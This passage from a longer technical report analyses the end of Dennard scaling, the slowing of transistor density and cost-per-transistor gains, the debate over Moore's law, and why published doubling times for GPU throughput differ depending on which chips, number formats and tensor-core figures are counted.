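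delay: (1/k²) / (1/k) = 1/k

The clock can therefore run k times faster.

**Power per transistor.** The energy used in switching is proportional to the capacitance C times the square of the voltage V. Multiplying by the clock frequency f gives the power:

C · V² · f: (1/k) · (1/k²) · k = 1/k²

Each transistor uses 1/k² as much power and takes up 1/k² as much area, so the power per square millimetre does not change.

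The industry usually shrinks transistors to 0.7 of their previous size, so k is about 1.4. A chip of the same area then holds twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, on the same total power. If all of them do useful work, throughput rises by a factor of k³, or about 2.8, with no extra heat.

Clock speeds rose faster than Dennard scaling alone would predict. The 4004 ran at 0.74 megahertz, and Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), about 5,100 times as fast. Features shrank by a factor of about 110 over those years, from 10 micrometres to 90 nanometres, so Dennard scaling accounts for a 110-fold rise in clock speed. Much of the remaining factor of 46 came from splitting each instruction into shorter steps, so the chip did less work per tick. Manufacturers also lowered the voltage more slowly than the scaling rule required, which made transistors switch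 faster but use more power.

As a result, chips were getting hotter well before Dennard scaling broke down. In 2003 Moore said that processors gave off about as much heat as a bright light bulb. Two years later he described a colleague's chart showing that chips' heat per unit area had passed that of a nuclear reactor and would reach that of the sun's surface within a few years if the trend continued. The chart was meant to persuade Intel to change course, and Moore said it had worked.

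### Why the voltage stopped falling

Lowering the voltage is the most effective way to save power, because power depends on the square of the voltage. Moore described how the industry had cut the voltage from 12 volts to 5, then to about 3, and then lower still. The obstacle to lowering it further was leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off.

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a certain threshold. Below the threshold the current doesn't stop completely but falls off exponentially:

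leakage current ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage / S)

Here S is the change in voltage that changes the current tenfold. For a conventional transistor at room temperature, S can't go below about 60 millivolts, and in practice it was often nearer 90. The limit comes from the heat energy of the electrons, so making the transistor smaller does not lower the limit.

Dennard scaling requires the threshold voltage to fall along with the supply voltage. If only the supply voltage falls, less voltage is left to drive the current and the transistor slows down. But lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.28 volts, one ordinary scaling step of 0.7, multiplies leakage by 10^(0.12/0.09), or about 22. When thresholds were high, leakage was so small that engineers could accept several such increases. By the early 2000s, leakage had become a substantial part of a processor's power use, and Moore called its growth "a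 steep exponential".

Electrons also leaked through the gate's insulator, which was only a couple of nanometres thick. In 2003 Moore described an experimental insulator, made of a different material, that cut this leakage a hundredfold. It could be thicker and still give the gate 50 percent more capacitance. But it did not remove the limit on the threshold voltage. Moore guessed that the supply voltage would stop falling at around one volt, though he noted that he had been wrong about many earlier limits. Two decades later, processors still run at roughly that voltage.

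Once the voltage stops falling, the same power formula gives a very different result:

| Effect of shrinking by k | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, clock rises by k | Fixed voltage and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Power per area | 1 | k² | k |
| Power per area when k = 1.4 | unchanged | doubles | rises 1.4-fold |

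These figures leave out leakage, which adds more heat. If designers had kept multiplying clock speed by 1.4 each generation, the heat from each square millimetre would have doubled each time. Even at a fixed clock speed, it would have risen by 40 percent per generation unless designers reduced power in other ways or left part of the chip idle. Transistors could keep shrinking and doubling in number, but running all of them at ever higher speeds would have produced too much heat.

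### Forecasts of 10 gigahertz and beyond

Clock-speed forecasts from Intel and the industry's roadmap around 2000 assumed that this would not happen so soon. In December 2000 Intel presented experimental transistors with layers as thin as three atoms and said they would allow processors with more than 400 million transistors to run at 10 GHz within five to ten years. *Moore's Law Holds*, a summary of the news on the gaming site Shacknews, shortened the time frame to "a few years" and described Moore's law as a doubling of speed. In June 2001 Intel forecast a billion transistors running at nearly 20 GHz by about 2007.

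The 2001 roadmap also gave clock speeds for future years. The last column below shows the fastest standard clock speed of any Intel desktop processor released by then, not counting short bursts above it:

| Target year | Forecast | Forecast clock (GHz) | Reached by then (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Roadmap | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | Roadmap | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | Intel, 2001 | nearly 20 | 3.8 |
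| 2010 | Intel, 2000 (latest date) | 10 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | Roadmap | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| 2016 | Roadmap | 28.8 | 4.0 |

Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and reached 3.8 GHz the next month. It did not sell a desktop processor with a standard clock of 4 GHz until 2014. In 2010 IBM sold a mainframe processor that ran at 5.2 GHz, with more elaborate cooling than a desktop computer has, but this was still less than half the roadmap's figure for that year.

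Intel's clock speeds rose from 0.2 GHz in 1995 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, doubling about every two years. The roadmap forecast slower growth, with speeds doubling every three years until 2007 and more slowly after that. Its forecast for 2005 was only 40 percent too high, but its forecast for 2016 was too high by a factor of seven because growth had nearly stopped.

Intel's forecasts of transistor counts did much better. Its largest server processor in 2004 had 592 million transistors, about a year before Intel's earliest forecast date for 400 million. Another, with 1.7 billion, came out in 2006, a year before the date forecast in 2001 for a billion. Both ran at about 1.6 GHz. Intel had forecast the number of transistors and their speed together, from the same experimental devices, but only the forecast of their number came true.

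A 2004 column in Microprocessor Report pointed out that Moore's law is about the number of components, which was still rising. Journalists at the time were treating Intel's retreat from higher clock speeds as the death of the law. Chipmakers could use the extra transistors for several cores on one chip instead of a single faster one.

### The slowdown in performance

How fast a program runs depends on how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle, as well as on clock speed. Tuomi notes that the 8088, an early personal-computer processor, took on average 12 cycles to carry out one instruction, while processors of 2002 could complete three or more instructions per cycle. Better design could therefore, in principle, have made up for clock speeds that had stopped rising.

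The standard record of what happened is in the textbook *Computer Architecture* by John Hennessy and David Patterson. In its sixth edition they chart the performance of single processors on benchmark programs. The growth rates are theirs, and the doubling times follow from them:

| Period | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 |
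| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 |

When growth was fastest, performance doubled every 20 months, the rate Moore gave. House's rule was therefore a slightly optimistic but fair approximation for about 17 years. From 2003 to 2018, it would have predicted 1,024-fold growth, but the growth rates in the table compound to about ninefold.

These rates are approximate because no single set of test programs covers the whole period. Most of the later figures use benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, which computer makers founded in 1988. Tuomi describes how manufacturers learned to write compilers, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, to do especially well on these benchmarks. That was one reason the organization replaced the tests in 1992. Such effects could shift a growth rate by several percentage points, but they are too small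 to explain the fall from 52 percent to 3.5 percent.

The slowdown was hard to see in the performance trend itself. In a February 2003 talk, Moore looked at three decades of Intel's performance data, saw "no sign of decelerating" and thought growth might even have sped up. Hennessy and Patterson date the slowdown to that same year. The evidence for it was in power and leakage, the physical quantities behind the performance curve, and Moore went straight on to warn about both.

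Adding cores did not restore the old rate for most programs, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. If a fraction p of a program's work can be divided among n cores, the program runs faster by the factor

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Amdahl's law limits how much extra cores can speed up a program. When 90 percent of the work can be divided, 16 cores make the program only 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Extra cores help most with work that divides almost completely, such as the matrix multiplication that GPUs spread over thousands of arithmetic units.

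### Computations per joule

A chip that already uses all the power its cooling can handle can do more computations per second only by doing more per joule. Energy efficiency is therefore a useful measure of how much the end of Dennard scaling slowed progress in computing. In 2010 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues found that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1940s. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 83 and the second by 14.

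Dennard scaling predicts a slowdown of this kind. The energy of one switch is proportional to C · V², which falls by a factor of k³ when the voltage shrinks with the transistor, but only by a factor of k when the voltage stays fixed. With a new generation every two years and k equal to 1.4, energy per switch would halve every 1.3 years if the voltage shrank and every four years if it didn't. The measured rate after 2000 is between these two rates, which suggests that designers made up part of the loss in other ways, for example by using fewer switches per computation. Dennard scaling can't fully explain the earlier trend, because that trend began with vacuum tubes.

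Some products improved much faster than the average. AMD reported in 2020 that its laptop processors had become 31.7 times as efficient in six years, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed that the company had beaten its target. But AMD measured efficiency in typical use, in which a laptop is idle most of the time. Much of such a gain can come from using less power when the processor is idle, which doesn't make it faster at full load.

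## Transistor growth since 2010

Since about 2010, transistor counts have grown more slowly than Moore's law predicts. The largest products have stayed fairly close to the old pace, mainly because manufacturers now put several dies in one package. Transistor density is rising slowly, and the density of on-chip memory has almost stopped rising. As a result, engineers disagree about whether each new process still makes transistors cheaper.

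### The slowdown in the data

Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, graphs CPU transistor counts from 1975 to 2025, with the geometric mean for each year, a straight line fitted to the whole period, and a line showing doubling every two years. He concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" but gives no growth rate. The fitted line measures only the average rate over the fifty years, so the evidence for a slowdown has to come from the yearly means. Koomey's firm and MIT built the underlying database together and plan to release it in November 2026, though MIT had first announced it for late 2024 or early 2025. Until it is released, outsiders cannot check which processors went into each year's mean.

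The geometric mean describes a typical CPU, whereas Moore plotted the most complex circuits on sale. If manufacturers release more small, cheap processors, the mean can fall behind even while the largest chips keep up, as they did until 2020. According to TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, doubling every two years from Intel's 4004 gives 54 billion transistors in 2020, which is what Nvidia's A100 GPU of that year had.

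Since then, transistor growth on the largest dies has slowed too. Nvidia's Rubin of 2026 has 336 billion transistors, so each of its two main dies has at most 168 billion. Between the A100 and Rubin, the count per package doubled every 2.3 years, but the count per die took at least 3.7 years to double. In a 2023 talk, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said transistor counts were doubling closer to every three years than every two (Sims, *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*). Epoch AI found a similar doubling time of 2.89 years for AI chips.

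### Density and area

Higher density and larger dies both contributed to the growth from the 4004 to the A100:

| | 4004 (1971) | A100 (2020) | Doublings | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 188 | 66 million | 18.4 | 2.7 |
| Area (mm²) | 12 | 826 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Transistors | 2,250 | 54 billion | 24.5 | 2.0 |

Three-quarters of the doublings came from higher density and the rest from larger dies. But the A100 is within 4 percent of the largest die that standard equipment can print in one exposure, so dies had little room left to grow. Even if density had kept rising at its long-run rate, the transistor count on the largest dies would have slowed to a doubling every 2.7 years.

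Density growth has also slowed. The Belgian research centre imec, which draws up roadmaps with the large chipmakers, says logic density grew about 50 percent a year from 1998 to 2010, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth has been markedly slower since, according to *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

### Logic and memory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPUs, publishes the density gain of each new process over an earlier one. The gains for logic, the circuits that calculate, differ from those for static random-access memory (SRAM), which holds data on the chip close to the arithmetic units. The last column is for a chip that mixes the two with analog circuits, such as those that send signals off the chip:

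| Process | Compared with | First production | Logic | SRAM | Mixed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 16 nm | 2018 | 3× | 2.6× | – |
| 5 nm | 7 nm | 2020 | 1.8× | 1.3× | – |
| 3 nm (N3E version) | 5 nm | 2023 | 1.6× | 1.0× | about 1.3× |
| 2 nm | N3E | 2025 | 1.2× | 1.1× | 1.15× |

TSMC gives the logic figures for 7 nm and 2 nm on its website, and also gives the one for N3E. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* gives the 5 nm figure. Together, the last three steps made logic about 3.5 times as dense in seven years, a doubling every 3.9 years. TSMC expects its next full generation, A14, to increase density by a little more than 20 percent in 2028, a rate that would double it only about every 11 years.

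Intel has slowed too. Its 14 nm process reached volume production in 2014 and its 10 nm process in 2019. Intel claimed a 2.7-fold density gain between them, which works out to a doubling every 3.5 years. For 18A, which competes with TSMC's 2 nm process, Intel claims about 30 percent more density than its previous process, Intel 3.

SRAM has shrunk less than logic. The area of TSMC's smallest memory cell, which stores one bit, fell from 0.070 square micrometres at 16 nm to 0.027 at 7 nm and 0.021 at 5 nm. TSMC first promised 20 percent more memory density at 3 nm, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC N3 Nodes Show SRAM Scaling is Hitting the Wall*, but the cell in the first 3 nm version was only about 5 percent smaller, at 0.0199 square micrometres, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* reported. The memory cells in N3E, a cheaper 3 nm version, are no smaller than those at 5 nm,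 according to James in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*.

Reports disagree on whether the SRAM cell shrank again at 2 nm. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, written before TSMC presented its paper, gives an area of about 0.0175 square micrometres. LaPedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, gives 0.021, the same as before, based on a later and more detailed presentation. The later figure fits the other data better. Shrinking the cell from 0.021 to 0.0175 would raise density by 20 percent if nothing else changed, but TSMC reported a gain of only 10 percent. LaPedus also reports that TSMC reduced the area of the control circuits around the cells, which could explain the gain without a smaller cell.

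The difference is partly because logic circuits still had wasted space, which engineers have reduced by rearranging the circuits to need fewer wiring tracks or smaller transistors. An SRAM cell is usually six tightly packed transistors, and designers have been compressing it for decades. Moore made the same point about CCD memories in 1975, when he concluded that designers could gain little more through cleverness. SRAM also depends on closely matched transistors, and random differences between transistors increase as they shrink.

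AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* explains that TSMC's mixed figure assumes a chip of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits. If these are shares of the area, and the three parts become denser by factors L, M and A, then

gain for the whole chip = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.3/M + 0.2/A)

For N3E, with L = 1.6 and no improvement in the other two, this gives 1.23, slightly below TSMC's rounded figure. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, so even if logic shrank to nothing, the chip would only become twice as dense. TSMC's mixed figures for 3 nm and 2 nm multiply to 1.5 over five years, a doubling time of 8.6 years. Logic alone had a doubling time of 5.3 years over the same period.

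The mixed figure is probably too pessimistic for AI chips. The number of transistors per die rose by at most a factor of 3.1 from the A100, made at 7 nm, to Rubin, made at 3 nm, on dies of nearly the same size. TSMC's logic density gains over those two steps multiply to 2.9.

### Why node names mislead

Logic became about 3.5 times as dense from the 7 nm process to the 2 nm process. If the names were lengths, it would have become about 12 times as dense. Nothing that determines the spacing of transistors in a 2 nm process is 2 nm long. The distance from one transistor's gate to the next is about 48 nm, according to 聯合新聞網's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*, a Taiwanese news report on imec's 2026 roadmap.

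Density has also improved less evenly than the process names suggest. TSMC's 16 nm process had a better transistor than its 20 nm process but kept the same wiring dimensions, so it was hardly denser. This made the threefold density gain from 16 nm to 7 nm look unusually good.

On imec's roadmap, the gate spacing falls only to 45 nm at A14 and then stays at 42 nm from about 2030. Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. A cell's area depends on its height as well as the gate spacing, so density can still rise if cells get shorter. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes this shift in focus to cell size as a redefinition of Moore's law.

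The largest change imec plans is to stack the two types of transistor that every logic circuit needs, which now sit side by side. DonanımHaber reports that this could raise density by up to 80 percent and dates its first use to 2034, while 聯合新聞網 gives 2033. Even an 80 percent increase would be less than one doubling, and it would come about eight years after 2026.

### The limit on die size

A lithography machine prints a chip by shining light through a patterned plate called a mask. Lenses reduce the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer, which then moves so the machine can print the next copy. The largest image is 26 by 33 millimetres, which limits a chip's area to 858 square millimetres. The newest machines, called high-NA, can print finer features but cover only half that area per exposure, so the limit may become smaller.

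*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) describes how joining several dies in one package gets round this limit and lets manufacturers place memory chips right beside the processor. TSMC's main method mounts the dies on a base with very fine wiring, which carries far more data than the connections on an ordinary circuit board. Moving data between dies still takes more energy than moving it within one. Cerebras instead runs wires between neighbouring exposures on the same wafer and leaves the wafer nearly whole.

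Splitting a chip into several dies can also save money, because a defect then ruins only one small die. AMD estimated that its first Epyc server processor, which had four dies of 213 square millimetres each, cost 59 percent as much as a single die with the same functions would have. Rubin does not save money this way, because each of its main dies is already about as large as possible. Its second die adds transistors but costs roughly as much as the first.

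Whether such a package counts as one chip under Moore's law depends on which part of Moore's argument we apply. In his graphs he counted the components on one piece of silicon, and by that measure a package of two dies is two chips. But he also wrote in his 1965 article that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts, separately packaged and connected. A buyer who programs Rubin as a single GPU has little reason to care how many dies it contains.

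The case for counting dies separately is stronger in forecasts. Adding another full-size die raises the transistor count without the fall in cost per transistor that drove growth in Moore's account. Growth from added dies can continue for as long as customers pay for more silicon and the package can supply power and remove heat.

### Cost per transistor

Each new process makes a wafer more expensive. The cost per transistor falls only if the number of working transistors on the wafer rises faster than its price:

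cost per transistor = price of a wafer / working transistors on the wafer

TSMC does not publish wafer prices, but Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated them in 2020 at about $2,900 for 28 nm, $9,300 for 7 nm and $17,000 for 5 nm. They also estimated that a processor with a fixed number of transistors would cost $453 to buy from the factory at 28 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. The cost per transistor thus roughly halved between 28 nm and 7 nm, processes introduced about seven years apart. It stopped falling at 5 nm, where wafer price and logic density both rose by a factor of 1.8.

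Others think the decline ended earlier. Milind Shah of Google told a 2023 chip conference that the cost of a transistor had been flat since TSMC's 28 nm process of about 2012. Intel argued in 2017 that its own cost per transistor was still falling because it was raising density faster than usual at 14 nm and 10 nm. But poor yields then delayed Intel's 10 nm process by years, and low yield raises the cost of each working transistor. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whose costs are measured and whether they are planned or actual.

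At 3 nm, costs rose partly because some layers needed more than one exposure with extreme ultraviolet light, the most expensive kind of lithography. James notes that TSMC went back to single exposures for some layers in N3E, which lowered cost but also density. This choice doesn't show up in a node name or in a chart of the densest available process.

Because the mixed-chip gain at 2 nm is 15 percent, each transistor on a typical chip gets more expensive if a wafer costs over 15 percent more than at 3 nm. Unconfirmed reports in Taiwan's trade press have put prices at about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $30,000 for a 2 nm one. If they are right, the cost per transistor has risen by about 30 percent on a mixed chip and 25 percent for pure logic. Prices usually fall as a process matures, so the increase may not last. Lammers reported that Geoffrey Yeap, who led the 2 nm project at TSMC, said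 the process had met its goals "at the projected cost", but this doesn't show whether the projected cost per transistor was lower than at 3 nm.

Fabrication plants are also becoming more expensive. Gelsinger said that the cost of a modern plant had risen from about $10 billion to $20 billion in seven or eight years. According to Sims, the consulting firm IBS predicted that a 2 nm plant would cost about $28 billion, 50 percent more than a 3 nm plant. If both plants produced the same number of wafers, the plant cost per transistor on a mixed chip would rise by about 30 percent.

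These increases are still much smaller than Rock's law predicted. Under that law, also called Moore's second law, the cost of a plant doubles every four years, so the $2 billion of 1995 would have grown to about $256 billion by 2023. Gelsinger's $20 billion implies a doubling every 8.4 years.

### Whether Moore's law is dead

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has declared Moore's law dead many times since 2017. Sims recounts that he did so in 2022 in reply to complaints about the prices of new graphics cards, and *Quote of the day by Jensen Huang* (Wilson, 2026) still linked the remark to GPU prices four years later. Huang was talking about performance doubling every 18 months at the same cost, which adds a price condition to the usual 18-month rule. He is right that this no longer holds. Moore's 1965 argument also depended on falling cost, and the evidence on recent processes gives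 Huang some support there too.

Philip Wong, then TSMC's head of research, said in 2019 that Moore's law was alive because transistor density was still increasing. TSMC's own figures show that density is increasing, but not doubling every two years. Kevin Zhang, another TSMC executive, said in 2024 that he didn't care whether the law was alive or dead as long as TSMC could keep improving its technology. imec's view is broader still. According to GameStar's German article *Ihr habt euer Handy einem Gesetz zu verdanken*, it expects stacked transistors, new materials and specialized chips to continue the law. A definition that broad makes the law hard to refute, because almost any improvement counts as a continuation.

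Each side's definition also suits its business. Nvidia designs chips, so it benefits if customers credit its designs for the chips' progress and blame manufacturing for their prices. Intel and TSMC need customers to keep paying for new manufacturing processes.

Gelsinger was the most specific. He said Moore's law still held but conceded that its "Golden Age" was over and that doubling now took about three years. He also hoped that Intel would go from 100 billion transistors per package to a trillion by the end of the decade. That would require doubling every 2.1 years from 2023 to 2030. At the three-year rate, Intel would reach only about 500 billion, so the remaining factor of two would have to come from putting more silicon in each package.

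## How fast GPU throughput has grown, and why published rates disagree

Published estimates of how long GPU throughput takes to double range from 0.8 to 3.8 years. They differ mainly because researchers included different chips, measured throughput in different number formats, and disagreed about whether tensor-core figures continue the older series or start a new one. Scatter among the chips explains little of the range.

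### The published rates

Epoch AI's 2023 study covers 47 accelerators, chips that speed up AI work, all of which researchers had used in notable machine-learning experiments. Most are GPUs, but some are Google's own designs. Epoch fitted its trend to the 45 chips for which it had peak 32-bit throughput on ordinary arithmetic units, excluding tensor cores. It had already found almost the same rate in earlier data on 470 GPUs, only 26 of which were commonly used in machine learning. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, used a later Epoch database and estimated that 16-bit throughput grew 36 percent a year. He counted tensor cores and formats designed for AI as gains on top of that rate.

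Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group looked only at Nvidia's datacenter GPUs. For each number format, they switched to the tensor-core figure once a GPU's tensor cores supported that format. When Nvidia presented Huang's law in 2024, it compared the top speeds of five GPUs, each in its fastest format.

| Estimate | Chips | Period | What is counted | Doubling time in years (interval) | Annual growth |
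|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | – | from 1975 | Transistors per chip | 2 | 41% |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32, ordinary units | 2.31 (2.14–2.51) | 35% |
| Epoch AI | 91 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP16 | 2.91 (1.94–5.83) | 27% |
| Epoch AI | 45 accelerators | 2010–2023 | FP32, ordinary units | 2.3 (2.1–2.6) | 35% |
| Rahman | over 170 accelerators | to 2024 | FP16 | 2.3 | 36% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16, dense | 1.43 (1.4–1.5) | 62% |
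| Same | 102 | 2007–2025 | FP16, with sparsity | 1.27 (1.2–1.3) | 73% |
| Same | 102 | 2007–2025 | FP32, dense | 1.67 (1.6–1.8) | 51% |
| Same | 18, each year's best | 2007–2025 | FP16, dense | 1.32 (1.2–1.4) | 69% |
| Same | 66 with many 64-bit units | 2011–2024 | FP64 | 2.06 (1.9–2.2) | 40% |
| Same | 33 with few 64-bit units | 2008–2025 | FP64 | 3.79 | 20% |
| Huang's law | 5 Nvidia GPUs | 2016–2024 | FP16 at the start, sparse FP4 at the end | 0.8 | 138% |

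The intervals for the 470-GPU data are 95 percent intervals, and the others are 90 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues show theirs only on a chart, so the ones in the table are approximations from two numbers they do publish: the sample size n, and R², the share of the variation in (logarithmic) throughput that the fitted line explains. In a simple regression,

slope / standard error = √(R² · (n − 2) / (1 − R²))

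For dense 16-bit throughput, R² is 0.91 and n is 102, so the slope is about 32 times its standard error. A 90 percent interval extends 1.66 standard errors either way, or about 5 percent of the slope. For 32-bit throughput, the MIT interval of 1.6 to 1.8 years is entirely below Epoch's 2.1 to 2.6. A larger sample would therefore not make the two groups' estimates agree.

Epoch AI has also published other rates. When it announced its hardware database, it said that raw operations per second had risen about 20 percent a year, which would be a doubling every 3.8 years. The announcement does not specify a number format, so Rahman's 36 percent is the better figure to use. Del Sozzo and colleagues quote Epoch's 32-bit rate as 28 percent, a doubling every 2.8 years. There seems to be no newer estimate for individual chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, tracks performance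 per dollar and the total computing power sold.

### Which chips to include

The broadest samples tend to give the slowest growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a team of economists led by Martin Baily that found 32-bit throughput rising 23 percent a year, a doubling every 3.3 years. The economists' data included laptop and desktop GPUs and left out tensor cores. Epoch AI's database is narrower and includes a GPU if someone used it to train a notable AI model or if a major cloud company rents it out for AI work.

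Sampling only the chips that people chose for AI can distort the growth rate, because those choices change over time. In the 470-GPU data, throughput doubled every 2.00 years for the 26 machine-learning GPUs and every 2.31 years for the whole set, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Epoch suggested that AI laboratories may have started buying better GPUs. A laboratory that used mid-range cards in 2012 and the most expensive ones in 2020 would raise the sample's growth rate even if no GPU improved faster.

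BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's slide deck, quotes an Epoch estimate that 16-bit performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. That is a doubling every 1.5 years, close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' MIT estimate of 1.43 years. The same caution applies to this apparent agreement, because the Epoch estimate describes the chips that supercomputer owners installed and so depends on what they chose to buy and how often they replaced their chips.

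Fitting only the best chips can raise or lower the estimated growth rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues picked the GPU with the highest average throughput across three formats in each year, and found faster growth than for the full set. Small, low-power cards such as the T4 and L4 lower the full set's average in later years. In Epoch's analysis, top GPUs had a doubling time of 2.69 years, which was longer than for GPUs in general. Epoch chose its top GPUs mainly by performance per dollar in the month of release, which favours cheap cards over fast ones.

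Counting only Nvidia's flagship GPUs, with the number format and type of unit held fixed, shortens the doubling time slightly. The Tesla C870 of 2007, the first GPU in the MIT data, had a peak of 0.35 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 of 2022 reaches 67 trillion in the same format on its ordinary units. That is 191-fold growth in 15 years, or a doubling every 2.0 years. This is about 0.3 years shorter than Epoch's 2.3, so the choice of chips leaves most of the gap between the Epoch and MIT rates unexplained.

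### Tensor cores in the 32-bit series

The H100's tensor cores have a separate 32-bit rate of 495 trillion FLOP/s. That is 1,414 times the C870's rate, or a doubling every 1.4 years. Both estimates compare the same two GPUs over the same period, so the difference between doubling times of 2.0 and 1.4 years comes entirely from which of the H100's units are counted.

Since the A100 of 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have supported 32-bit work through TF32, a 19-bit format that covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32 but keeps fewer digits. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat the two as one format because they want to know how fast a GPU can do work that programmers think of as 32-bit. Epoch lists them separately. The MIT doubling time of 1.67 years therefore includes a change of format as well as a new kind of circuit, and scientists who need all the digits of FP32 have not seen throughput grow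 that fast.

Epoch measured the size of the jump by comparing number formats on the same chip. On average, TF32 on tensor cores was about five times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 16-bit tensor arithmetic was eight times as fast, and 8-bit integer arithmetic was 13 times as fast. At a doubling every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain would take about seven years. The H100's gains were larger, about 15-fold in 16 bits. Epoch attributes only part of these gains to shorter numbers, because the H100's designers also optimized it for these formats.

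### The join in the 16-bit series

Nvidia's datacenter GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic until the P100 of 2016. For every earlier GPU, Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit figure instead. From 2016 they use the 16-bit speed of the ordinary units, and from the V100 of 2017 the 16-bit speed of the tensor cores. Their trend line is a single exponential through all three, so it passes through two jumps:

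| Part of the series | Peak throughput (trillion FLOP/s) | Growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C870 (2007) to P100 (2016), both in 32 bits | 0.35 to 9.5 | 27× | 1.9 |
| P100, from 32 to 16 bits | 9.5 to 19 | 2× | – |
| P100 to V100 (2017), from ordinary units to tensor cores | 19 to 125 | 6.6× | – |
| V100 to B300 (2025), both on tensor cores | 125 to 2,250 | 18× | 1.9 |
| Whole series | 0.35 to 2,250 | 6,400× | 1.4 |

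(The B300 is the Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia rates it at 2,500 in its largest systems, but the MIT data use a slightly slower version.)

Throughput doubled about every 1.9 years both before and after the two jumps. The fitted doubling time of 1.43 years doesn't match any long stretch of the series, because it averages this steady growth with a 13-fold gain in little more than a year.

A regression uses all the chips, and the effect of a jump on it can also be calculated. Suppose the points are evenly spaced over T years, and the series jumps by a factor J after a share s of that time. The jump alone then adds

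6 · s · (1 − s) · ln J / T

to the fitted slope. A jump halfway through has the largest effect, and both of these came close to the middle of the 18 years. The formula suits the series of each year's best GPU, which has about one point a year and a slope of 0.52. The doubling in 2016 adds 0.06 to that slope. The change to tensor cores was worth about 4.6-fold after allowing for a year of normal growth, and adds 0.13. Without them the slope would be about 0.34, a doubling every 2.0 years. The same subtraction for all 102 GPUs leaves 2.3 years, exactly Epoch's figure, although some of that is luck because those GPUs are not evenly spaced.

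Structured sparsity adds another jump because it doubles peak throughput from the A100 onwards but not for earlier GPUs. Including it shortens the fitted doubling time from 1.43 to 1.27 years.

AMD introduced its version of tensor cores in 2020, three years after Nvidia. In 2017 Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic, but by 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Since Nvidia's throughput grew 18-fold over those eight years, AMD's grew about 100-fold, doubling every 1.2 years compared with every 1.9 for Nvidia. AMD's rate overstates how quickly it improved its established designs, because the period includes its one-time jump from adding tensor cores, while Nvidia's jump came at the start.

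### The case for pooling and the case for separating

Del Sozzo and colleagues pool ordinary units and tensor cores because both take up space on the same die, so Nvidia can remove some of one to fit more of the other. In the B300, Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit units to make room for more tensor cores. That change looks like slow progress if a researcher tracks only the ordinary units.

They can also reasonably defend using 32-bit figures for GPUs before 2016. A programmer who wanted 16-bit arithmetic on those GPUs had to run it on the 32-bit units, so it ran at the 32-bit speed. Epoch's older data listed 16-bit speeds about 60 times lower than the 32-bit speeds for 20 GPUs, and Epoch dropped those figures as probable errors. Many were probably correct, since Nvidia's consumer cards of 2016 ran 16-bit arithmetic at 1/64 of the 32-bit rate. But a sensible programmer would have used 32-bit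 arithmetic on those cards, so the 32-bit figure is still more useful.

Epoch argued for separate trends partly for practical reasons. In 2023 it had 16-bit tensor-core figures for only eight accelerators and TF32 figures for seven, too few to estimate a reliable growth rate. It also noted that training often still used longer formats, because shorter ones can make a model less accurate, and that specialized hardware and new formats were recent developments that made precise predictions difficult. A trend at a fixed format at least compares the same operation throughout.

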